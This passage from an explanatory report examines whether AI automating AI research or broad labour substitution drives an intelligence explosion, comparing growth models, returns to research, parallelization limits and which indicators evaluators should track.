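AI may also help with only some parts of a training system, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce temporary "growth spurts". By Amdahl's law, eliminating nearly all of one half of the computation can at most double the efficiency of the whole system, and progress then stalls until the other half improves too. Some improvements also have low limits. If a piece of code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, its speed can at most double. Such a spurt would be a false alarm for anyone watching only the pace of progress.

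Data may similarly run short. For example, removing poor text from training data seems to be a one-time gain. But AI might be able to keep producing new practice problems for models to train on.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) works out how fast AI has to take over research tasks. Like Ho and Whitfill, Tadepalli doubts that weak researchers can match a strong one, however many there are, and so separates improvements in capability from improvements in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute, the computing used to run trained models.

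Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks in unlimited quantities, and the human researchers move to the other half. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, research output can rise at most about sixfold. If the elasticity were zero, output could only double, as in Amdahl's law. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit rises to about 370-fold, but only for a company with unlimited AI labour. If the company's chips provide three times as much labour as its human researchers, output can rise at most fourfold, however many tasks AI can do.

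An explosion therefore needs both capability and efficiency. If AI isn't capable enough, the tasks left to humans become the bottleneck, and if it isn't efficient enough, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread more thinly as it takes on more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both must be above 1 for an explosion.

### Working out the two returns

The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli uses continuous growth rates of 0.92 a year for efficiency and 0.86 a year for staff, so efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year and staff by about 2.4. The return is therefore 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

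The capability return takes more steps because nobody has a complete list of research tasks:

- METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous rate of 1.93 a year.
- Better software accounts for about 45.8% of that growth. The rest comes from more training computing, which an explosion on fixed chips would not have.
- Tadepalli converts task length into a share of research work with an exponent of 1.31, fitted to tasks that METR has timed people doing. At that value, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.
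- Multiplying the three gives 1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93 = 1.16. The share of work that needs people therefore shrinks at a continuous rate of 1.16 a year, or by about 69%.
- Dividing by 1 − 0.61 = 0.39 converts this into the growth rate of the limit that human tasks place on research, which is 2.97.
- Dividing by the growth of research staff gives 2.97/0.86 = 3.45.

Both returns are above 1, but efficiency only just. A reduction of about 6% would bring it down to the threshold.

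The capability return looks more than high enough for an explosion, but Tadepalli fitted the exponent behind it to only 15 timed tasks, those that took people more than four hours. Including every task over one hour lowers the exponent to 0.52 and the return to about 1.4. Keeping the original exponent but setting the elasticity between tasks to zero also gives a return of about 1.4. Making both changes lowers the return to about 0.5, which is too low for an explosion.

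To see how much such uncertainties matter, Tadepalli drew each input at random from a range of plausible values and repeated this 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1: an explosion | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence and on the model being right, so it is not a forecast that an explosion has a 49% chance of happening. The sensitivity analysis is more useful. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from how efficiency growth combines with the other inputs. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency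 growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

This gives evaluators a reason to track how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, as well as which new tasks it can do. Estimates of that rate vary widely. Tadepalli gives half the weight to a rate of 1.17 a year, which other researchers inferred from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The other half is split equally among three estimates of training efficiency (0.99, 0.92 and 0.09). Using only the highest estimate would raise the efficiency return to 1.36, and using only the lowest would cut it to 0.10.

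The lowest estimate comes from Gundlach's work on large training runs. Training efficiency rose roughly 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6. If inference efficiency depends on scale in the same way, the loop is far from accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. It is unclear whether it does, because the price data suggest much faster gains but cover only a few open models over a short period.

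Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental computing. Dividing by 1.15, Ho and Whitfill's growth rate for labour and experimental computing combined, would lower the efficiency return to 0.8. But the model may understate the loop's strength, because it treats AI with better research judgement than any human only as a more efficient worker on existing tasks, and some forecasters expect superhuman judgement to drive much of the acceleration.

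### Limits on running research in parallel

The standard equation accounts for researchers getting in one another's way, but it sets no limit on how many can help. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so a year's progress would take a little over two hours. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this kind of extrapolation is implausible. Two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one discovery, whereas a factory that doubles all its inputs can double its output.

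A project can use only so much research effort at any moment. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once. Tools for dividing, coordinating and combining the work can raise the limit on how much effort a project can use. Trammell calls these tools "parallelization technology" and mentions Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example.

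What happens after AI takes over the research depends on how fast this limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research labour, the usual models still apply.
- If it rises more slowly than labour but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

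Past estimates of r can't distinguish between these cases. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so the historical data show little about what happens when researchers are plentiful. An r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict an explosion with fixed inputs, though an r below 1 would still rule one out.

AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy starts with everything the others know and can read their code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell accepts that this could greatly increase how many can work together, but a one-time increase doesn't remove the limit. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them may not make up for a lack of different views. For example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than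 one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell's argument applies mainly to the number of researchers. AI could also speed up research by becoming more intelligent, and further training might eventually make a team of AI systems think in more varied ways than a human team. The limit on parallel work is therefore a good reason to distrust timelines that rely on millions of copies of an AI, but a weaker reason to expect no explosion at all.

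Hardly anyone has tried to measure how many AI agents can usefully work on one problem at once. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as reducing the compute needed to train NanoGPT, a small language model, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or spend their time coordinating. Repeating the test as coordination tools improve would show how quickly that size increases. NanoGPT is small enough that evaluators outside the AI companies could probably run the experiment.

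### Long training runs

Even perfectly coordinated researchers would have to wait for some results. Many calculations in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once without necessarily finishing any of them sooner. If every doubling of software quality required a new three-month training run, a company could achieve only four doublings a year. The last three doublings would then take nine months, rather than the two months they take in the timetable based on Chan, Winter and colleagues' figures.

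Eth and Davidson reply in their report for Forethought that better software can shorten training runs. If an improvement halves the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, a company whose runs take three months can train either an equally good model in six weeks or a better one in three months. But a company that keeps using these savings to shorten its runs will gain less ability from each run.

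However, engineers can improve a finished model without another long training run, by making it cheaper to operate, giving it better tools or training it further on particular skills. Long training runs therefore seem more likely to limit the loop's eventual speed than to prevent it from starting.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

All these limits reduce how much extra research a company gets from better AI. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how large that gain must be for progress to accelerate without more people or computing, and then compare it with what companies have reported. They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

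- **How much algorithms improve with research effort.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort. Dividing the two growth rates, ln 3/ln 3, gives 1.
- **How much research effort rises with AI capability.** This is the unknown, written here as ε.
- **How much capability rises with better algorithms.** Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores have risen by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training computing, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing.

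The condition is therefore 1 × ε × 6.5 > 1, which means ε must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Gaining one more ECI point requires algorithms about 15% better, which take about 15% more research effort. If the extra point increases research effort by at least that much, the increase is enough to gain the next point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

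Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not yet clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold increase is about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. A gain of 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold uplift.

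The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. The fourfold figure comes from a staff survey about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. The figure also describes only how much more people get done, and research depends on computing too. If labour has a weight of one-third and the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 1, a fourfold uplift in labour multiplies research effort by only about 1.6, which lowers the 9% a point to 3%.

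The 15% threshold is no more certain. It relies on an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, which uses data that end in 2023 and covers only the initial stage of training. An estimate for the whole development process is tenfold a year. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the observed 9%, and the conclusion would reverse. The threshold could also be too low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, and algorithms aren't improving faster to match, the threshold is higher than 15%. Companies don't publish how they divide their research spending, so outsiders can't tell how large this correction should be.

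A single average also hides whether the gain from each ECI point is rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest points probably help more than earlier ones. METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before is consistent with this, but it measures the total speed-up, while the condition depends on how much each further point adds. Evaluators would need a new estimate for every major model to see whether the gain per point is approaching the threshold.

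## The case that broad labour substitution matters more

Even if automated AI research can speed itself up, most of AI's effect may still come from automating ordinary work. Erdil and Barnett made this case in March 2025, in the same Epoch AI article as their argument about computing power for experiments. They were responding to the heads of the leading AI companies, who tend to describe AI's benefits as scientific breakthroughs. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, expected AI's effect on scientific progress to outweigh all its other effects.

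Erdil and Barnett argue that research explains only about a fifth of past growth in what US workers produce per hour, and that output responds far more to extra labour than to extra research. They add that a researcher's job requires nearly every ability that other jobs do. They therefore expect AI to disrupt ordinary work, on a scale that everyone notices, before it can fully take over research. If they are right, evaluators should pay more attention to ordinary work skills than to research skills.

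### How much growth comes from research

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics divides growth in output per hour into three parts: more capital per hour worked, a more skilled workforce, and total factor productivity (TFP), which is the growth the other two don't explain. From 1988 to 2022, output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year, and TFP accounted for about 0.8 percentage points of that.

Erdil and Barnett then ask how much of the 0.8 came from research. The agency credits privately funded research with 0.2 points. For government research, they rely on *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which credits it with about a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points. Research therefore contributed 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about 21%. Capital accounts for around half of the growth in output per hour, and much of the rest comes from better management, practice on the job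 and the spread of know-how between firms. The US invests about five times as much in capital as in private research ($5 trillion a year compared with $1 trillion), and capital has contributed about five times as much to growth.

The 21% is somewhat too low because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* covers only spillovers, the benefits to firms other than the one that paid for the research. It leaves out the direct benefits to the firm that paid, which the agency measures in a separate index. That index is available in *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a table in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, and implies about 0.12 points a year. On the other hand, Fieldhouse and Mertens lowered their estimate for government research in December 2025, from a quarter of TFP growth to a fifth.

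| Contribution to yearly growth in output per hour | Erdil and Barnett | With both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Private research, spillovers | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Private research, direct benefits | not counted as research | 0.12 points |
| Government research | 0.2 points | 0.16 points |
| Total | 0.4 points | 0.48 points |
| Share of 1.9% growth | 21% | 25% |

The argument still holds if the share is 25%, but other accounting methods give research a much larger role. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2000) attributes 50% of US growth between 1950 and 1993 to the rising share of the world's workers who do research. It attributes another 10 to 15% to population growth, which raises incomes in the paper's model because more people are available to discover ideas.

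Jones assumes that ideas drive long-run growth. Erdil and Barnett reply to such models that TFP varies between places and periods for many reasons besides research. But their own method credits the growth from a new machine to capital, even though somebody had to invent the machine. Preliminary work by Jones and Tonetti (2026) shows how closely invention and capital are connected. Within single tasks, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity, so the main benefit of past automation was to move tasks to machines, which improve faster. This supports automating many kinds of work, but the benefit depends on machines continuing to improve.

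### What doubling labour or research would do

Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity of US output with respect to labour at about 0.6, and with respect to research at around a fifth of that, or 0.12. They don't show how they calculated the research figure, but it can be reproduced from their other figures. Capital has an elasticity of about 0.3 and explains 50% of growth, while research explains 20%, so if capital and research grew at similar rates, the elasticity for research is 0.3 × 20/50, or 0.12.

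Erdil and Barnett also consider an estimate more favourable to research, from work by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and others that attributes all TFP growth to research. Jones (2021) summarises it in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. With λ at 1, β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, is about 3 in the US data, so the returns to research effort, λ/β, are about a third. Erdil and Barnett round this down to 0.3.

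Doubling an input multiplies output by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity:

| Change | Elasticity | Extra output |
|---|---|---|
| Double all labour | 0.6 | 52% |
| Double research, Erdil and Barnett's estimate | 0.12 | 9% |
| Double research, if it causes all TFP growth | 0.3 | 23% |

Doubling the whole workforce adds much more output than doubling the number of researchers, even on the figure most favourable to research. But it also takes many more workers. Erdil and Barnett note that the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. On their figures, then, 20 times as many extra workers produce only about six times as much extra output. Each extra researcher therefore adds more than three times as much output as each extra worker across the economy, although extra researchers would also need equipment.

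This matters most while AI workers are still scarce. Erdil and Barnett would answer that companies put AI where it earns money, and most of the value of research goes to people who didn't pay for it. In a 2025 conversation for Epoch AI, Barnett said that a company like Anthropic would capture little of the value of biological research, so it would have little reason to devote most of its computing power to it. This argument is weaker for AI research, because a company that improves its own models keeps much of the benefit.

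The table also leaves out time. Jones explains that ideas differ from most goods because any number of people can use them at once. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that somebody wrote once. The benefits of research therefore last and spread widely, though they arrive slowly. If β is 3 and TFP grows at 0.8% a year, permanently doubling research effort raises output by about 7% after ten years, 15% after thirty and 26% eventually. Fieldhouse and Mertens similarly find that the effect of extra government funding for civilian research becomes clear only after 8 to 15 years.

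With these elasticities, doubling labour raises output more than doubling research, however many times both double. Research could have the larger effect if it increases the supply of labour, as AI research might. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r for AI software was 1.2, so doubling cumulative research effort makes the software about 2.3 times as good. If AI already does all the work in the economy, and better software is equivalent to more workers, that doubling multiplies output by 2^(1.2 × 0.6), a gain of 65%, compared with 52% from doubling labour directly. With r at 0.4, the bottom of their range, the gain is only 18%.

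Broad automation has a feedback loop too. A larger economy can invest in more machines and more AI workers, and firms learn by producing more. Erdil and Barnett think this could make growth at least ten times as fast as today. Comparing single doublings can't show which loop would compound faster.

### Whether past returns apply to AI researchers

These elasticities are based on human researchers, who are scarce and slow to train. One reader of the article objected that many research bottlenecks are human limits. People can keep only about ten things in mind, do several hours of hard thinking a day, and take nearly three decades to become scientists. Another critic thought Erdil gave too little weight to AI that is much faster and cleverer than any person. This critic expected technological progress to be much slower in a civilisation where the cleverest person was no cleverer than today's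 median and everyone's brain ran 50 times more slowly. Data on hiring more people of similar ability can't show whether this critic is right.

Erdil and Barnett reply that engineers have been automating parts of research for decades, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and, more recently, AI coding tools, and scientific progress has not exploded. This is reasonable evidence that automating some research tasks achieves little while people still do the rest, but weaker evidence about a laboratory where AI does everything. As another reader pointed out, they made this argument when AI had only recently become good at coding and many organisations had not yet adapted to it. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic came nineteen months later.

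An average for the whole economy can also hide large differences between technologies. Jones notes that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010. By 2010, companies needed 18 times as much research effort to maintain that pace as in 1971, which implies a β of about 0.2. If λ is 1, the returns to research effort were about 5, or 15 times the figure for the whole economy. AI research may be closer to chips than to the average. To counter that possibility, Erdil and Barnett rely on their argument that experiments would run short of computing power.

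### What a researcher's job requires

In early 2025, reasoning models were improving rapidly at mathematics and coding, which made scientific research look like some of the first work AI would take over. To test this, Erdil and Barnett took the tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, a US survey of occupations that rates how important each task is to the job. They judged whether AI could do each task using only abstract reasoning (language, logic and mathematics, including coding and writing reports).

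| Importance | Task of a medical scientist | Abstract reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Handle toxic materials safely | No |
| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, pesticides and microorganisms | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of disease | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse organ, tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardise drug doses and immunisation methods | Yes |
| 78 | Develop research methods and instruments | No |
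| 78 | Teach medical and laboratory procedures | Yes |
| 77 | Study health and bodily processes | No |
| 75 | Write journal articles | Yes |
| 75 | Write grant applications | Yes |
| 73 | Investigate the causes and spread of disease | No |
| 70 | Use laboratory equipment | No |
| 67 | Help health departments and industry develop standards | Yes |
| 60 | Advise doctors and researchers on medical uses of science | Yes |

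Only 6 of the 14 tasks passed, including only one of the five most important. Erdil and Barnett also had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use, and those that need someone physically present. Much of the work involved physical handling or long projects on a computer. Erdil and Barnett conclude that an AI able to do all of this work could also do most other jobs.

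The paper's labels for medical scientists are guesses, and some are debatable. For instance, it classes helping health departments with standards as pure reasoning, but not planning a study. The choice of occupation is a more serious problem. Most of the table describes laboratory science, including handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, which AI researchers don't do, so AI could take over AI research long before it could run a medical laboratory.

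Erdil and Barnett answer that digital research also requires the ability to operate software, work with colleagues and see a complicated project through. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) observed that AI already outperformed most engineers on narrow coding tasks but still needed engineers to supervise it closely. In the conversation with Barnett, Erdil explained such gaps with Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI often struggles with what people find easy. Evolution has made nearly everyone good at everyday skills such as handling objects, so it is hard for AI to match human performance there. Evolution did much less to make people good at chess. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing and software progress to get from the level of an ordinary club player to that of a world champion.

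But this reasoning doesn't support a single order for all jobs. If everyday physical skills are the hardest for AI, then AI research, which needs few of them, should be easier to automate than nursing or assembling furniture. Erdil and Barnett's order is more plausible for office work, which uses many of the same digital skills as AI research and often requires less originality.

Those digital skills have also improved quickly. In the 2025 conversation, Erdil mentioned that Claude had needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon game, and Barnett complained that OpenAI's web-browsing agent kept going round in circles. By 2026, Erdil was judging models by a much higher standard. He was then chief technology officer of Mechanize, a company that sells AI developers simulated workplaces for training their models. Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code* describes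 a test that gives models 24 hours to build software that imitates a Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. Models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 usually produced software that started games well but went wrong during play, because they never played the games to check their work. Erdil concluded that models still struggled with unfamiliar systems that fail in unexpected ways.

### Whether visible disruption would come first

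If research requires the widest range of skills, AI will be able to do many routine jobs first. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect waves of job losses, spread over several years or even decades, before AI causes explosive growth or transforms medicine. They expect these losses to change public opinion, and think it is a mistake to plan as if voters' feelings about AI will stay the same until it becomes transformative.

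They also expect broad automation to remain the main source of progress after AI can do research. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, give the example of MRI scanners, which nobody could have built in 1925 at any price. The scanners needed supplies of liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and affordable computers, which other industries had to develop first. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but few patients received it until the 1940s, when wartime investment made large-scale fermentation possible. Engineers drew on methods that industry had developed to make explosives, aviation fuel and rubber.

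These examples show that the rest of the economy can take decades to make use of a discovery, but not that it will adopt AI quickly. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the US think tank EIG, supports Erdil and Barnett by arguing that millions of new geniuses might not cause a productivity boom, because a shortage of good research may not be what holds growth back. But one possible cause of slow growth it lists is that ideas now spread more slowly from the most productive firms to others. If AI spreads slowly too, broad automation could arrive late even when models have the necessary skills.

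AI companies can adopt their own systems much faster than most employers can, and critics of the article gave several reasons to expect them to start with their own research:

- AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them could pay even if the first capable systems are expensive to run.
- Few regulations require a human to do the work.
- The companies understand the job and have records of how their own staff do it.
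- Research can tolerate many failed ideas if a few are very good, whereas surgery can't tolerate many mistakes.
- A company that automates research could use the resulting AI researchers to automate thousands of other tasks, so automating those tasks one by one may waste time and money.

Erdil and Barnett think automating ordinary office work will be more profitable for AI companies than automating AI research. Statements from 2026 suggest the companies have other priorities. Reed writes in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that the industry has converged on coding and AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reluctantly concludes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI will soon automate AI research from end to end. Given his position, this is also evidence about what one of the leading companies is preparing for.

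Even Mechanize, where Erdil and Barnett went after leaving Epoch, currently focuses on software engineering, although its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. Barnett and colleagues defend this focus by arguing that software is a multi-trillion-dollar industry on which much of the economy depends. Training AI to do software engineering should also help AI companies automate their own research.

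The jobs AI takes over first may not be the ones that matter most. Reed expects that automated AI research won't produce superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in every field) unless AI also learns from use in the real world. Someone who agrees could expect companies to automate AI research first and still think most of the effect will come from broad use of AI.

### What economic value leaves out

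One critic accepted that broad automation might add more to economic growth, but thought automating research would matter more for national power. A country that automated research on AI, chips, cyberattacks and weapons could gain a decisive advantage while its total output barely changed. Rivalry between governments might therefore push research automation ahead of uses that benefit consumers. Others objected that curing a disease is worth far more to people than it adds to economic output.

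Barnett replied to one such reader that the article compares how much output rises when different inputs grow. It doesn't claim that technological progress is unimportant, because progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and labour outside formal research. This is a good answer on medicine, as the history of penicillin shows. But it limits the thesis to economic output, so it doesn't address the point about national power. It also leaves open whether research automation is the greater danger, since a catastrophe could happen before any change in output.

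### What to track

Erdil and Barnett advise that ordinary abilities, such as browsing the web, using commercial software and doing standard office tasks, will probably be more important to track than performance on research tasks. They are discussing what AI companies can profitably build, and their advice suits investors and governments preparing for unemployment. For people worried about losing control of AI, it is good advice only if disruption at work comes early enough to serve as a warning. That requires that companies don't automate their own research first, and that the feedback loop from AI improving AI research is too weak to push capabilities far ahead of their effects on the economy.

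It also depends on having tests that predict which work AI will take over. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls complex benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to predict this, including GDPval, OpenAI's costly and carefully made test of realistic tasks from many occupations. There is also no obvious trend to extend. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil pointed out that AI had automated only a tiny share of the economy, so extending that trend would put full automation centuries away, which he doesn't believe.

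People who agree on what to track can still disagree on dates. In the 2025 conversation, Erdil's median estimate for when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row was about 35 years away, while Barnett's was 10 to 15. In late 2023 Erdil had thought it would take about 40 years for AI to be able to do any job that a person could do remotely, but he now said 30. He admitted that he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and about AI companies' revenue. In his 2026 remarks on testing, he again emphasised practical work and advised starting from what people try to use a model for and find it can't yet do.

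Erdil considered his miss on revenue much more informative than his other miss. He had expected the leading companies to take about ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion, but by 2025 he thought they would reach it in 2028 or 2029. Revenue is a sensible indicator of broad automation because customers have to find AI useful enough to pay for it. But a company earns no revenue from the models it uses for its own research, so an evaluator who relied on revenue could miss the automation of AI research.

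## Growth models that join research and the wider economy

Several recent growth models include both AI that speeds up AI research and AI that takes over ordinary work. In them, automated research improves AI, automated work raises income, and some of the extra income pays for more chips and more research. These models help in choosing indicators because they estimate how much each kind of automation adds to growth. In one of them, automating research on computer chips adds far more to growth than automating either AI software research or ordinary work.

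### The economic loop

AI that does paid work raises output. Some of the extra output goes into chips, data centres and research. These produce better models and more copies of them, which take over more work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second route, in which a growing economy produces more training data.

The loop can operate inside one company, which earns more as its models improve and can then buy more chips, even if national output hardly changes. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening, citing revenue growth of about threefold a year at AI companies, although outside investors still pay for most of these companies' spending. Because investors act on what they expect AI to earn, money can reach chip factories well before AI raises output much.

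The economic loop is slower than the software loop because extra income has to pay for factories, power supplies and finished chips before it adds computing power. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022. That is very fast for physical equipment, but in a software intelligence explosion the doublings would eventually take weeks. The economic loop could also run short of money if output grows too slowly to fund ever larger AI budgets.

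The economic loop can supply the computing power that the software loop might lack for experiments. Together, the two loops can therefore keep accelerating when neither could alone.

### When growth becomes explosive

In their NBER paper, Davidson and colleagues derive a condition for explosive growth, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising. It adds up the shares of human tasks that AI has taken over in four parts of the economy, each with its own weight:

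f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_G/(s × β_G) > 1

- f_Y is the automated share of tasks in producing goods and services.
- f_S, f_H and f_G are the automated shares of tasks in research on AI software, on computing hardware and on technology in general.
- β_S, β_H and β_G measure how quickly ideas get harder to find in those three fields, like β in the equation for the software loop.
- s is labour's share of national income.

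To see where the weights come from, suppose that the amount of AI labour rises by 1%. AI labour depends on how many chips there are, how good they are and how good the software is, and the extra 1% eventually improves all three:

- Output rises by f_Y per cent, once investment in other equipment has caught up, and the economy can afford f_Y per cent more chips.
- Software research effort rises by f_S per cent, which makes software f_S/β_S per cent better.
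- Hardware research effort rises by f_H per cent, which makes chips f_H/β_H per cent better.
- General technology improves by f_G/β_G per cent. A more productive economy also builds more equipment, so output and spending on chips rise by 1/s times as much.

If these four effects together add more than another 1% to AI labour, each round of the loop is larger than the one before.

Davidson and colleagues use values of 1 for β_S, 0.2 for β_H and 3.1 for β_G, with a labour share of about 0.6. The weights are then 1 for production, 1/1 = 1 for software research, 1/0.2 = 5 for hardware research and 1/(0.6 × 3.1) = 0.54 for general research. Dividing 1 by the total weight of the automated sectors gives the share of tasks that AI must take over in each of them:

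| Where AI takes over tasks | Total weight | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.54 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100%, and then only borderline |
| Production only | 1 | 100%, and then only borderline |
| General research only | 0.54 | Not enough even at 100% |

The row for software research gives the familiar condition for a software intelligence explosion. When β_S is 1, the returns to research effort, r, are also 1, so full automation produces steady growth, and any further boost would make that growth accelerate. In one simulation, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. The sum is then 1 + 0.05 × 6.54, or about 1.33, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Hardware research contributes about three-quarters of the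 0.33.

The last two rows fit the older economic theory. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing work on growth under transformative AI, find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate even if research were not automated, because machines could make more machines. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it on its own. The low weight on general research also supports Erdil and Barnett's doubts about how much AI scientists outside computing would add to growth.

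Crossing the 13% threshold might not have visible effects for a long time. If the sum is only just above 1, growth could take many decades to become explosive. The long-run growth rate also rises as automation approaches the threshold, slowly at first and then steeply. Automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double it, and automating 13% would make it explosive.

### Chip research as a third candidate

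If the weights are roughly right, hardware research has the most influence of any sector, but a choice between AI software research and the whole economy leaves it out. Automating 1% of the tasks in hardware research contributes as much to meeting the condition as automating 5% of the tasks in software research or production. Davidson and colleagues say in their shorter article that hardware research counts about ten times as much as production, but the values above give a ratio of five. Only the ratio of hardware research to general research is close to ten. If hardware research is not automated at all, the threshold for the other three sectors rises from 13% to 39%.

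Chip research also employs few people compared with the wider economy. AI could take over a fifth of the work without any visible change in employment statistics, and an evaluator who tested only for AI research skills might miss the change too. Checking a chip design for errors is similar to software engineering, but developing a new manufacturing process also requires experiments in a factory.

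The value of 0.2 for β_H comes from the history of computer chips and could be wrong for future chips, particularly if engineers are approaching physical limits. The table shows how changing one value at a time affects the weights and the 13% threshold.

| Changed value | New weight of that sector | Share needed everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| β_S halved to 0.5 | 2 | 12% |
| β_S doubled to 2 | 0.5 | 14% |
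| β_H halved to 0.1 | 10 | 8% |
| β_H doubled to 0.4 | 2.5 | 20% |
| β_H raised to 1 | 1 | 28% |
| β_G halved to 1.55 | 1.08 | 12% |
| β_G doubled to 6.2 | 0.27 | 14% |

The overall threshold is very sensitive to the value for hardware but hardly depends on those for software and general research. Hardware's first place is more certain than its exact weight. Hardware would lose first place only if β_H were five times as large or if r for software exceeded 5, well above the 3.6 at the top of the range that Davidson and Houlden considered plausible. The claim that automating software research is borderline on its own is less certain. It could easily be wrong in either direction, since published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1.

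The weights describe the eventual effect of automation, but not how soon it arrives. A better chip design takes years to become working chips in data centres. That delay makes hardware research less likely to cause a sudden acceleration. It also makes a warning more useful, because if evaluators saw AI taking over chip research, governments might have years to respond before most of the extra computing power existed. For AI software research, they might have only months.

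### Weak links

The 13% threshold depends on setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, which Davidson and colleagues call a simplification. This value rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do.

Economists call such tasks weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although nearly everything else worked. Charles Jones applies the idea to computing in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The computer on an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

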